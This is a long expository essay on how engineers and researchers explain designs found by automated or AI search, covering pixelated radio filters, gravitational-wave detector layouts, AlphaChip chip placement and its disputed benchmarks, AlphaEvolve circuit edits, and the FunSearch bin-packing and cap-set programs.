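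An engineer can therefore use such a structure as a part with a known function. Zhou and colleagues built Doherty amplifiers, which join two transistor amplifiers through a network called a combiner. The combiner must present each transistor with the right electrical load at both full and reduced power. They first used data on the transistors to work out exactly what the combiner had to do at its ports, then searched for a pattern that did it. Both prototypes reached more than 74 per cent efficiency at 2.75 GHz and stayed above 52 per cent when the output fell to an eighth of its maximum. Anyone who follows the equations can say what the combiner does and why the amplifier needs it. The amplifier can still be understood as a set of parts with known functions, and only the pattern inside the combiner lacks an explanation.

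Port measurements cover a limited range of frequencies, so they can miss an amplifier oscillating at a frequency far from the ones it is meant to amplify. Scattering parameters are also valid only while doubling the input doubles the output. This stops being true when a transistor is driven hard, so Zhou and colleagues tested their amplifiers separately with a signal like those in 5G networks. How much performance will vary with temperature or between production runs cannot be judged from a few working samples. An engineer with only port data must test each of these conditions, while one who knows why the structure works can often reason about them without a test.

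### Measuring the field above a filter

In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) measured the electric field across a pixelated filter, noting that measurements at the ports give no insight into how such a structure works. The filter was a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, each 0.9 mm wide, designed to pass low frequencies and block high ones. It passed signals up to 7 GHz and cut those above 9.5 GHz to less than a hundredth of their power. The team scanned a probe over it in steps of half a pixel. The probe is mostly glass, so it barely disturbs the field, and it contains a crystal that changes the polarisation of laser light in proportion to the electric field around it.

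At frequencies the filter passes, the field followed an unbroken path of metal from the input to the output, as in an ordinary transmission line. A gap one pixel wide surrounded this path and separated it from other pieces of metal, which Zhou and colleagues think may slow the wave by storing charge. At 8.2 GHz, where the filter starts to block the signal, standing waves appeared, and at 10 GHz most of the energy stayed near the input. The researchers liken this to a coupled-line filter, a standard design in which neighbouring strips of metal exchange energy.

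This explanation is tentative. The paper describes the field patterns as ones that "somewhat correspond" to those of conventional filters, and the researchers did not remove the separate pieces of metal to test whether the filter needs them. Still, the explanation shows that "cannot" is too strong for pixelated structures in general, since the search produced something like a transmission line without anyone putting one in the grid. But a low-pass filter with 169 pixels is an easy case. The probe measures fields outside a component, so it would be of little use for the buried layers of the chips from Southern California.

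### Detectors that physicists could explain

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long, and compares the light that returns. A passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

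The search began with a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) or a one-way optical router, with a mirror on each of its four sides. In a three-by-three grid, it could adjust up to 187 numbers, including laser powers, distances and the transparency of every mirror. A fully transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so the search could change the detector's layout by adjusting numbers alone. Finesse, a simulator that physicists in the field already used, calculated the sensitivity of each candidate design. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours.

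As a baseline, Krenn and colleagues optimised more than 50 parameters of Voyager, a proposed successor to LIGO's current detectors, for each type of signal. A design that beat this baseline therefore had to have a better layout as well as better settings. They report that 50 designs did, though their breakdown by type of signal adds up to 59. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, and the best for supernovae 1.6 times.

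The raw designs were far too complicated to read, so the team simplified them. A program set each mirror to its most or least transparent value and kept the change if it made little difference to the sensitivity. This is the same kind of ablation that Thompson used on his circuit, and it usually removed most of the lasers. The physicists then replaced parts by hand, substituting a single mirror for any pair that only shifted the phase of the light and a plain laser for any section that carried almost no signal. Finally, they optimised the simplified design again.

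The team explained three of the simplified designs in detail. In the supernova design and an all-purpose one, two lasers feed the arms from the side, whereas LIGO splits the beam of a single laser. When the team swapped Voyager's arrangement into one of the designs, the design responded in the same way, which confirmed that the odd-looking part serves a familiar function. The team also found that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, had proposed a similar layout decades earlier.

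The supernova design uses mirrors of only 10 grams, which the pressure of the light can move. To find out what this motion contributed, Krenn and colleagues simulated the design with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. They found that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew the underlying effect, called an optical spring, and the design generalises it.

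The third design, for detecting neutron-star collisions, was the least intuitive. One of its lasers enters through a recycling mirror, which sends light back into the detector, instead of directly through an arm. The team gave up half of the design's sensitivity to make it simpler, so their explanation applies to the simplified version rather than the design the search found. They published the other designs in an online collection after only automatic simplification, hoping other researchers would find new ideas in them. They report the computing time for the search but not how long their analysis took.

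Krenn had used a similar approach in quantum optics. *Automated search for new quantum experiments*, which he published with Anton Zeilinger and others in 2016, describes a program that combined standard laboratory components and calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce. One of its solutions led physicists to a general technique for entangling photons by overlapping the paths of photons from different sources, so that nothing reveals which source they came from. A later program, from 2021, represented each experiment as a graph and deleted connections as long as the experiment still worked, leaving a graph small enough for a person to interpret.

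### Why the detectors were easier to explain

The detector search built everything from lasers, mirrors and a few other devices that physicists have studied for decades. Removing a mirror from one of its designs leaves a smaller arrangement that an expert may recognise, whereas removing a pixel from a chip pattern leaves only a slightly different pattern. Chips can also be designed from familiar parts. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had a language model design a 240 GHz transmitter with standard engineering software. The model used conventional blocks, including an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna, so each part of the result has a name and a known function.

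The physicists needed a trusted simulator both to run the search and to test their explanations. But chip designers have reliable simulators too, so this can't account for the difference. A simulator can also be trusted only for the effects it includes. The score for most of the detector designs left out thermal noise, the random motion of the mirror surfaces caused by heat. Krenn and colleagues found only after simplifying their designs that this noise was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. They had to optimise them again with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. When the score sampled too few frequencies, the search also produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Nobody has built any of these detectors, whereas the chips exist and have passed measurements.

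The effort put into explaining a design may matter as much as the vocabulary available to describe it. The physicists simplified their designs by machine and by hand, but fully explained only three. The public accounts of the Princeton chips mention no comparable attempt. At 24 seconds per simulation, an engineer could spend about 90 minutes testing the effect of flipping each pixel individually in a 15 by 15 pattern. This would identify any pixels that have no effect, but it might show that nearly every pixel contributes a little, which would leave the pattern about as hard to explain as before.

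## Chip layouts and arithmetic circuits produced by AI

A digital chip's function is separate from its layout, unlike that of a pixelated radio chip, where moving a piece of metal changes what the chip does. Engineers first choose a digital chip's logic gates and how they connect, then decide where each gate sits on the silicon. An AI system that only places the gates can produce a layout no engineer would draw, and the chip will still compute the same thing. Google has used such a system, AlphaChip, for parts of its own AI chips since 2020. The dispute over AlphaChip is about whether its layouts are better than those from other methods, not whether they compute the right thing. Google and OpenAI have since let AI change the logic as well, which requires a different kind of check.

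### How AlphaChip places macros

The layout stage starts from a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, small ready-made gates that can number in the millions. A few hundred may be macros, much larger blocks that are often memories. Macro placement means positioning the macros so that they don't overlap and the standard cells fit around them. Good positions keep wires short, which reduces power use and signal delay.

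The wires don't exist yet at this point, so engineers estimate their length. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, gives the usual estimate for a group of pins that must connect, which is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

length = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

For example, pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) give 3 + 4 = 7. A program sums this figure over all connections in the netlist.

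Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they last revised in November 2025, describe how AlphaChip works. It divides the area into a grid, and a neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. After the last macro, a simpler algorithm positions the standard cells in clusters, treating the connections as springs. A program then computes the proxy cost, a quick stand-in for the quality of the finished chip:

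proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wires will be. The network receives its reward, the negative of this cost, only when the layout is complete. Google's researchers first pre-train the network on other blocks, then continue training it on the block they want to lay out.

### Checks before manufacture

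Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* summarises an interview with Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work at Google and later founded a chip-design company. According to this investor's summary, AlphaChip produced curved and doughnut-shaped layouts that human designers would not have risked. The risk would have been to the chip's speed and power use. Engineers protect its function by running the same automatic checks, called sign-off, on every layout, however unusual.

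A design-rule check measures the drawn shapes against the factory's limits, such as the smallest gap allowed between two wires. A layout-versus-schematic comparison extracts a netlist of transistors and connections from the shapes and compares it with the intended netlist. If two wires touch by accident, the two netlists don't match. Timing analysis adds the delays along the paths between storage elements and reports any signal that would arrive too late for the clock.

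The fourth check is necessary because layout software also edits the netlist, swapping in stronger gates and adding repeaters to long wires. An equivalence checker proves that the edited circuit still gives the same output as the original for every input. Checkers commonly pair up the storage elements in the two versions and compare the logic that feeds each pair. The two outputs are joined through a gate that gives 1 only when they differ, and a solver searches for an input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the two pieces of logic are equivalent. Testing every input individually would be infeasible for an adder of two 64-bit numbers, which has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

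None of these programs requires an explanation of why a macro is where it is. Cheng and colleagues ran layouts from people, AlphaChip and several other methods through the same commercial software. All passed the design-rule check except those for one test circuit in one technology, where the same fault in how the test blocks were drawn affected every method's layouts, including the human ones. Timing analysis found some signals in every layout that arrived too late, so each layout would have needed more work or a slower clock.

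The checks depend on the factory's rules and delay figures, and they can't detect errors in the original netlist. Within those limits, they work because AlphaChip only moves ready-made parts whose behaviour is already known. The logic-gate abstraction therefore still holds, unlike in Thompson's tone circuit.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's researchers introduced the method in *Nature* in 2021. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", and that it beat two other automated methods, simulated annealing and RePlAce. Simulated annealing makes random moves and swaps, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, an academic program, moves all the components at once.

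Markov, a specialist in chip layout, objects that the paper gave chip measurements for only five private blocks and left out basic facts, such as how many macros each block had. The six hours did not include pre-training. The paper also claimed better timing, although the proxy cost contains no timing analysis and timing results vary widely from run to run. Markov concludes from experiments by other Google researchers and by Cheng and colleagues that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also repeats allegations of research misconduct from a former Google employee's lawsuit.

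Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reject those allegations. *Nature* investigated, let the paper stand and published an addendum. Goldie and colleagues' main technical reply is that Cheng and colleagues' first assessment, in 2023, did not test the method described in *Nature*. They say it skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. It also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, stopped training too early, and tested circuits based on older, larger manufacturing technologies. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind comparison from 2020 on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation,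 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that.

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method. They point out that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies he relies on and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng helped write RePlAce.

In their revision, Cheng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections. They started from the pre-trained network Google released in August 2024, raised the number of collecting processes to 256, trained for twice as long and added test circuits in a 7-nanometre technology. They still used 8 graphics processors, citing advice from Google's engineers that this was enough. On the one test circuit Google has published, their runs reached a lower proxy cost than Google's own (0.761 against 0.787), which suggests that they ran the method properly.

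They compared methods on three public circuits, each in three technologies. Simulated annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip had the smaller timing violations in most of them. Human experts did better than AlphaChip overall in five of the six cases that involved the two larger circuits. A commercial tool from Cadence had the shortest wires in all but one case. These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre technology:

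| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Total timing violation (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 |
| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 |

Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on this circuit, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's tool used fewer than 3. They conclude that annealing and human experts remain superior. They seem right about the human experts, but the timing results make annealing's advantage less clear than their summary suggests.

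The two sides also test on different circuits. Google's evidence comes from its own blocks, which outsiders don't have, and the critics' evidence comes from public circuits, on which Google has published very little. A network pre-trained on TPU blocks could be excellent at laying out more TPU blocks and mediocre on other circuits. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi says that people can't call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction as of November 2025. Google's continued use of the layouts is some evidence of their quality, particularly since Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust them. It shows that the layouts were good enough for a demanding customer, but not how well the best alternative would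 have done on the same blocks.

Reading the layouts would not have helped either side. A layout is a readable list of components and coordinates, but even an expert can't tell from the coordinates how late the slowest signal will be. Markov notes that predicting timing accurately at an early stage is an unsolved problem for every kind of layout, because so much depends on how the software later routes the wires. To compare two layouts, someone has to finish both and measure them.

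Checking a layout's wire length requires having its files. *Benchmarker* (Rana, Bacchav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving ChiPFormer, another AI placement method. One conference paper gives ChiPFormer's average wire length as 1.67 and another as 3.35, on a scale where RePlAce gets about 2.15. ChiPFormer is either well ahead of RePlAce or far behind it, and nobody can tell which because its layouts are unavailable. A short script could recompute the wire length from the files, as the organisers of placement contests have done since 2005.

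### Whether tidy layouts work better

Proxy cost predicted timing poorly in the BlackParrot test. The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the smallest timing violation, while the annealing layout had the best proxy cost and the largest violation. In all nine cases, the human layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's layout but better timing. Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 good AlphaChip layouts of a single circuit by proxy cost and compared that ranking with rankings by final results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the match was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing violation.

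In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six leading AI placers with ChiPBench, a benchmark that takes 20 circuits, including processors and AI accelerators, through the whole design process. They found the final speed, power and area unsatisfactory, even though methods like these do well on the intermediate scores that researchers usually report. They attribute much of this to the placers' tendency to overlook regularity and data flow.

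Human designers typically line up macros in neat rows near the edges, which leaves one large open area for standard cells, and put blocks that pass data to each other side by side. These habits also make a layout easier to follow, because a colleague can see where data enters, which memories it passes through and where it leaves. If they also make the chip faster, an automated search that ignores them will produce a layout that is both harder to read and slower.

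The evidence that tidiness improves timing is suggestive, but human layouts differ from AlphaChip's in many other ways, so their better timing can't be credited to tidiness alone. RePlAce, which treats components as electric charges that push each other apart and has no rule favouring neat rows, also beat AlphaChip on every final measure in the BlackParrot test. Some kinds of order can make a layout worse. Markov shows an orderly-looking layout in which the grid spreads small macros evenly across the chip. Its wires are 60 per cent longer than those in a layout by RePlAce, which doesn't use the grid.

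Regularity probably helps for physical reasons, such as leaving room for cells and wires, and makes layouts easier for people to read as a side effect. A cleaner test would reward a placer for regularity and change nothing else, as Clune and colleagues did when they added a connection cost to their evolving networks. If the finished chips improved, designers would have a reason to reward readable layouts even if nobody read them.

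### Letting AI change the logic

AlphaChip does not change the netlist, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes AI editing the circuit itself. The system uses a language model to rewrite code and keeps the versions that score well. It started with the description of an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, and the goal was to reduce its area and power use without changing its function.

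AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of a TPU circuit that removed unnecessary bits. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits. If a circuit uses 12 bits for it, the top three are always 0, and the gates that handle them are inert. TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. The change was written in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use to describe circuits, so the designers could read it as they would a colleague's edit. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, this helped build trust.

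The same paper acknowledges that the software that turns Verilog into gates made the same improvement on its own at a later step. The example shows that an AI edit to a circuit can be readable and easy to explain, but the edit was small. Larger changes to arithmetic could be harder both to understand and to verify. Equivalence checkers work best when two circuits share many internal signals, because they can match those signals and prove the rest in short steps. Two multipliers with different designs share few such signals, and multipliers have long been hard for these programs.

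In June 2026, OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running language models (OpenAI, 2026). The design took nine months from start to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power onto the chip.

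The best public evidence about how strange these optimisations were comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who discussed them on a company podcast released on 13 October 2025, before the chip had a public name (OpenAI, 2025). He said that OpenAI gave its models components that people had already optimised and got "massive area reductions". He did not think any of the changes were "ones that human designers couldn't have come up with". He said OpenAI's experts usually recognised a change as something already on their list, but about twenty items down, and would have needed another month to reach it.

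Brockman's remark calls for some caution because he was promoting the chip, and because recognising an idea afterwards is easier than finding it. OpenAI's announcements include no circuits or before-and-after measurements, so outsiders can't check what he said. The remark is still informative because he could have told a more exciting story. If it is accurate, the search did better because it tried more ideas than the engineers had time for, and the engineers could still explain the results.

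Brockman recalled that as a deadline approached, the team had to choose between studying the optimisations and letting the search continue. They kept it running and looked at the results afterwards. A team can safely work in this order if automatic checks catch errors in the meantime. OpenAI says AI also shortened its verification work, but gives no details.

Jalapeño's designers explicitly aimed to make the chip clear and predictable for both people and AI to program, so they let programmers control where data sits and when parts of the chip communicate. OpenAI says this structure makes the difficult job of dividing work across the chip more manageable for AI.

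## Packing rules written by language models

Google's chip designers could follow AlphaEvolve's circuit edit because it was ordinary Verilog. Google DeepMind argues more broadly that people can understand what AlphaEvolve and FunSearch find because both systems produce code, which people can read. Herrmann and Pallez tested this argument on two short rules that FunSearch wrote for packing items into bins. They could explain one rule from its code, but needed several rounds of experiments to explain the other, even though it is only three lines of arithmetic.

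### Why older evolved programs swell

Genetic programming evolves programs by randomly splicing and changing them, and these programs tend to fill up with inert code, such as an instruction that adds zero or calculates a value that nothing uses. Researchers call this code introns, after the stretches of DNA that don't code for protein, and the resulting growth bloat. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) notes that early studies found introns made up most of the code.

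One long-standing theory is that inert code protects useful code. Suppose a program consists of ten useful instructions. Any random change hits one of them, and most such changes do harm. If the same ten instructions sit among 90 inert ones, nine changes out of ten do nothing. The two programs get the same score, but the padded one has more offspring that still work, so padded programs take over the population. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) traces the theory to Andrew Singleton. The theory fits Walter Tackett's observation, described in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), that programs grew in proportion to how strongly the search selected for high scores and did not bloat when it ignored scores.

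*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tested the theory in a simulation where some programs carried instructions that never ran. When each program could mutate only once, longer programs did better than shorter ones that ran the same code. The advantage disappeared when every instruction had its own chance of mutating, because the unused instructions then no longer made the useful ones less likely to mutate.

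### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write programs

FunSearch replaces the random edits with a language model, and padding should offer little protection against a model that rewrites the whole function. However, FunSearch has only a weak preference for short programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that it groups programs with identical scores on every test input. It picks a group by score, then tends to pick the shorter programs within it. Length therefore only breaks ties, and FunSearch does not penalize a program for being much longer if it scores slightly better.

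FunSearch runs ten separate populations of programs to keep the search from getting stuck on one idea. Every four hours it discards the five populations whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a top program in one of the other five.

The *AlphaEvolve* paper describes evolving whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, while FunSearch evolves a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. The user marks the blocks of code that may change and can supply background material for the language model, which responds with search-and-replace edits. AlphaEvolve can try the new program on easy tests first and drop it if it does badly. It can also optimize several scores at once, and it needs thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch used millions. One optional score comes from a language model that grades qualities such as simplicity, so users can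 select for clear code.

AlphaEvolve's users also choose whether the program builds a solution directly or searches for one, as in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. Someone who understands a search procedure may still not understand the solution it finds.

### Packing one item with c12

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. First fit, a standard method, puts each item into the first bin with enough room. Best fit chooses the bin where the item leaves the least space, and worst fit chooses the open bin where it leaves the most.

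FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin with enough room. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first of them if several tie. For one set of tests, item sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin held 150 units. The best rule for these tests, which Herrmann and Pallez call c12, looks only at how much space the item would leave:

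| Space left after packing | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when three open bins have 45, 55 and 75 units left. It would leave 5, 15 or 35 units, so c12 scores the bins 2, 0.97 and 0.99 and puts the item in the first, as best fit would. Without that bin, best fit would use the bin with 55 units left, while c12 would use the one with 75. If the bin with 55 units left were the only open one, c12 would start a new bin.

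The rule c12 either fills a bin almost completely or leaves plenty of room in it. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20 units, so nothing fits in a gap of 15, but a gap of 35 can still take another item.

An empty bin is always available and scores 0.99, so c12 never chooses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez point out that a person could therefore delete several of its conditions. Five of the eleven branches have no effect on which bin is chosen, since without them the same bins would all score 0.98, which is still below 0.99. These branches remained even though Romera-Paredes and colleagues had removed unused lines, renamed variables and added comments before publishing the programs.

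Over 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, c12 needed 2.0 per cent fewer bins than best fit on average. Herrmann and Pallez then restated its rule plainly in a new program, which uses best fit for gaps of up to about 7 units and otherwise first fit for gaps above 21. The two programs used the same number of bins in 68.8 per cent of the sequences and never differed by more than one bin. The explanation implies that c12 should do badly on short sequences, because it saves space for later items that may never come, and it did do worse than best fit on average below 90 items. A trained reader can predict what c12 will do and explain why it works, so it is interpretable as well as readable.

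### The neighbouring bin in c14

In another set of tests, each bin held 100 units and item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, here roughly bell-shaped with an average of about 40. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that with 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.68 per cent more. With 100,000 items, the excess was 3.79 per cent for best fit and 0.03 per cent for FunSearch's rule.

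Herrmann and Pallez call this rule c14. Its first line calculates a score for an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units left:

*f*(*s*, *b*) = (*b* − *c*)² / *s* + *b*² / *s*² + *b*² / *s*³

Here *c* is the largest amount of space left in any bin, which is the full 100 units whenever the list includes an empty bin. The next line makes the score negative for every bin that the item wouldn't fill exactly. An expert can follow the rule up to this point. *f* almost always falls as *b* rises, so the change of sign gives emptier bins higher scores. If the rule stopped here, the item would go into a bin that it fills exactly, or into a new bin if there is none.

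The last line is `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`. It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin's neighbour in the list has nothing to do with how well an item fits, but it can decide where the item goes. The table shows the scores for an item of size 40 when the open bins have 45, 55 and 75 units left and an empty bin comes after them:

| Space left in bin | Score before the last line | Final score if the order is 45, 55, 75 | Final score if the order is 75, 55, 45 |
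|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −76.9 | −76.9 | −24.4 |
| 55 | −52.6 | 24.4 | −33.3 |
| 75 | −19.2 | 33.3 | −19.2 |
| 100 (empty) | −6.4 | 12.8 | 70.5 |

In one order, c14 puts the item into the bin with 75 units left. In the other, it opens a new bin because the fullest bin comes just before the empty one.

Herrmann and Pallez write that they could not interpret the last line of c14 from the code alone, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with what worst fit would have done. When both methods used an open bin, they usually chose the same one, but c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not. Herrmann and Pallez found that in those cases worst fit generally left less than about 20 units of space in the bin. They concluded that c14 takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest open bin if the item would leave more than about 20 units there, and opens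 a new bin if not.

This is much the same strategy as c12's, with a threshold of about 20, although the only numbers in the code are 1, 2 and 3. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the summary is only approximate. In the example above, it gives the bin with 75 units left for both orders, which is wrong for one of them.

They are right that their main finding came from watching c14 run. Even a reader who knows every line of c14 has to do the arithmetic to tell where the next item will go. But the shape of the formula led them to compare c14 with worst fit, so their claim that a completely opaque algorithm would have required the same analysis is slightly too strong.

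Readable features can also mislead. Herrmann and Pallez examined a rule that a competing system, Evolution of Heuristics, produced for the same Weibull tests. In that system, a language model writes both an idea in words and the code for it. A comment in the rule's code describes one line as a term to "penalize large bins", but the line adds 0.5 to the score of bins with more than four times as much space as the item needs, which makes the rule more likely to choose them.

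A preference for short programs would not have prevented any of this. The code for c14 is much shorter than the code for c12 but far harder to understand.

### A replacement with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had learned into a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. If the item would leave at most *a* units free in some bin, it goes into the tightest such bin. Otherwise, a standard method such as first fit or worst fit chooses among the bins where the item would leave at least *b* units free. If there is no such bin, the rule opens a new one.

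For the sizes from 20 to 100, the best version used first fit with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24 and needed 0.71 per cent fewer bins than c12 on average. For the Weibull sizes, the best version used worst fit with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 and beat c14 by 0.12 per cent. Herrmann and Pallez describe these two as performing similarly. But FunSearch had evolved c12 and c14 for these distributions, and many other values of *a* and *b* did nearly as well. All the experiments, including the tuning, ran in a few minutes on a laptop.

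The new rule is also easier to adapt. Herrmann and Pallez confirmed an earlier finding by Sim, Renau and Hart that rules like c12 and c14 do badly when the distribution of item sizes changes. On one Weibull distribution with larger items, c14's results were too poor to fit on the chart. A fixed choice of *a* and *b* is just as specialised, but people who know what the two numbers do can retune them, while nobody knows which part of c14 to change.

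Someone who knows why the rule works can also predict where it will fail. The rule suits long sequences in which few items are very small. If bins have capacity *C* and every item is smaller than *b*, the rule can leave almost *b* units unused in each bin, and it can need up to *C*/(*C* − *b*) times the minimum number of bins. With *C* = 150 and *b* = 24, that is up to 19 per cent more bins than necessary.

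This comparison does not show that people would have found the rule without FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez write that knowing in advance that something beat best fit may have helped them. They also built on an observation by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who had noticed that several of FunSearch's rules use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez made that description precise, and they accept that their study in a sense supports the partnership FunSearch's developers had in mind, in which a search proposes solutions and researchers look for ideas in them. They found no earlier work on packing items from these particular distributions, so perhaps nobody found a better rule before 2023 only because nobody had looked for one.

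Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Glia*, got a similar formula when they used FunSearch to write a rule that decides which processor in a cluster should handle each request to a language model. The rule was a weighted sum of several signals, which they say offers "limited interpretability" and depends on arbitrary weights. Their own system, Glia, has language models measure the cluster and form a hypothesis before they change any code. After about ten unsuccessful experiments, it found that 26 per cent of requests were being evicted and restarted, and it traced the problem to memory. Its final design came with a stated reason for the change and cut the average completion time to less than half that of a standard method. Hamadanian and colleagues are promoting a rival system, but they reasonably point out that FunSearch receives only a program's score, so it has no way to determine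 why the program did well or badly.

Van Stein and colleagues propose adding the missing analysis to the search. They would test many variants of each algorithm to measure what each component contributes on different types of problem, then use the results to guide the next round of proposed algorithms.

### A symmetry in the cap set programs

The best evidence for the claims of FunSearch's developers comes from mathematics. A cap set is a collection of vectors, each a list of *n* entries that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors lie on a line. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. FunSearch evolved a function that gives every vector a priority, and a fixed program then added vectors in order of priority, skipping any that would put three on a line. The result was therefore always a valid cap set, whatever the function. For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512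 vectors, against a previous record of 496, but it did so in only four of 140 runs.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues then worked out an explicit description of the set. They noticed that the first 128 vectors contained no zeros, which is exactly half of all such vectors. To find out which half, they went back to the code, which compared entries in mirrored positions (the second with the last, the third with the second-last and the fourth with the third-last). A vector without zeros is in the set exactly when at least two of these three pairs match. They found similar conditions for the other 384 vectors. The full description resembled a known construction in six dimensions, the Hill cap.

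They got more out of a related problem. An admissible set is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, and finding better recipes raises the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with *n*. FunSearch's first program for a 12-dimensional admissible set raised this bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers wanted to understand the program, so they ran FunSearch again with a different score:

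score = size of the set − 0.000001 × number of rejected vectors

A vector counts as rejected if it had a higher priority than some member of the set but would have broken the rules. The researchers expected a function to be easier to interpret if it described the set closely and left the fixed program less to filter out. The penalty could never outweigh a single extra member, because there are only 531,441 possible vectors in 12 dimensions.

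The new function was longer than the old one, but its regularities were easier to see. It treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group didn't change a vector's priority. The researchers found that the set itself had the same symmetry, which fewer than 1 per cent of complete sets of this type have. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets. This left far fewer possibilities to search, so FunSearch could work in higher dimensions, and a set of 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the exact value is still far from settled.

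This meets Herrmann and Pallez's standard for a scientifically interesting idea, which is that people can explain it without the code and use it to design something new. Their criticism covers only bin packing. In the slides *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, calls the symmetry a case of actionable interpretability.

The difference probably comes from the problems. Large cap sets have exact regularities, and a short program can hardly generate one without using them. Packing random items well requires only a rough threshold, which many formulas can produce without including it explicitly. Even in the mathematical work, people understood the symmetry better than they understood the programs. The function used to build the 24-dimensional set multiplies by powers of 0.95 and 0.02 that have no obvious meaning.

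### Google's scheduling rule

Google also uses a packing rule from AlphaEvolve in its data centres. A system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines, and each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its spare processor capacity is stranded, because no further job can use it. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule for ranking machines and evolved a replacement, which the *AlphaEvolve* paper prints in full:

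score = −(*p* + *m* + *m*/*p* + *p*/*m*)

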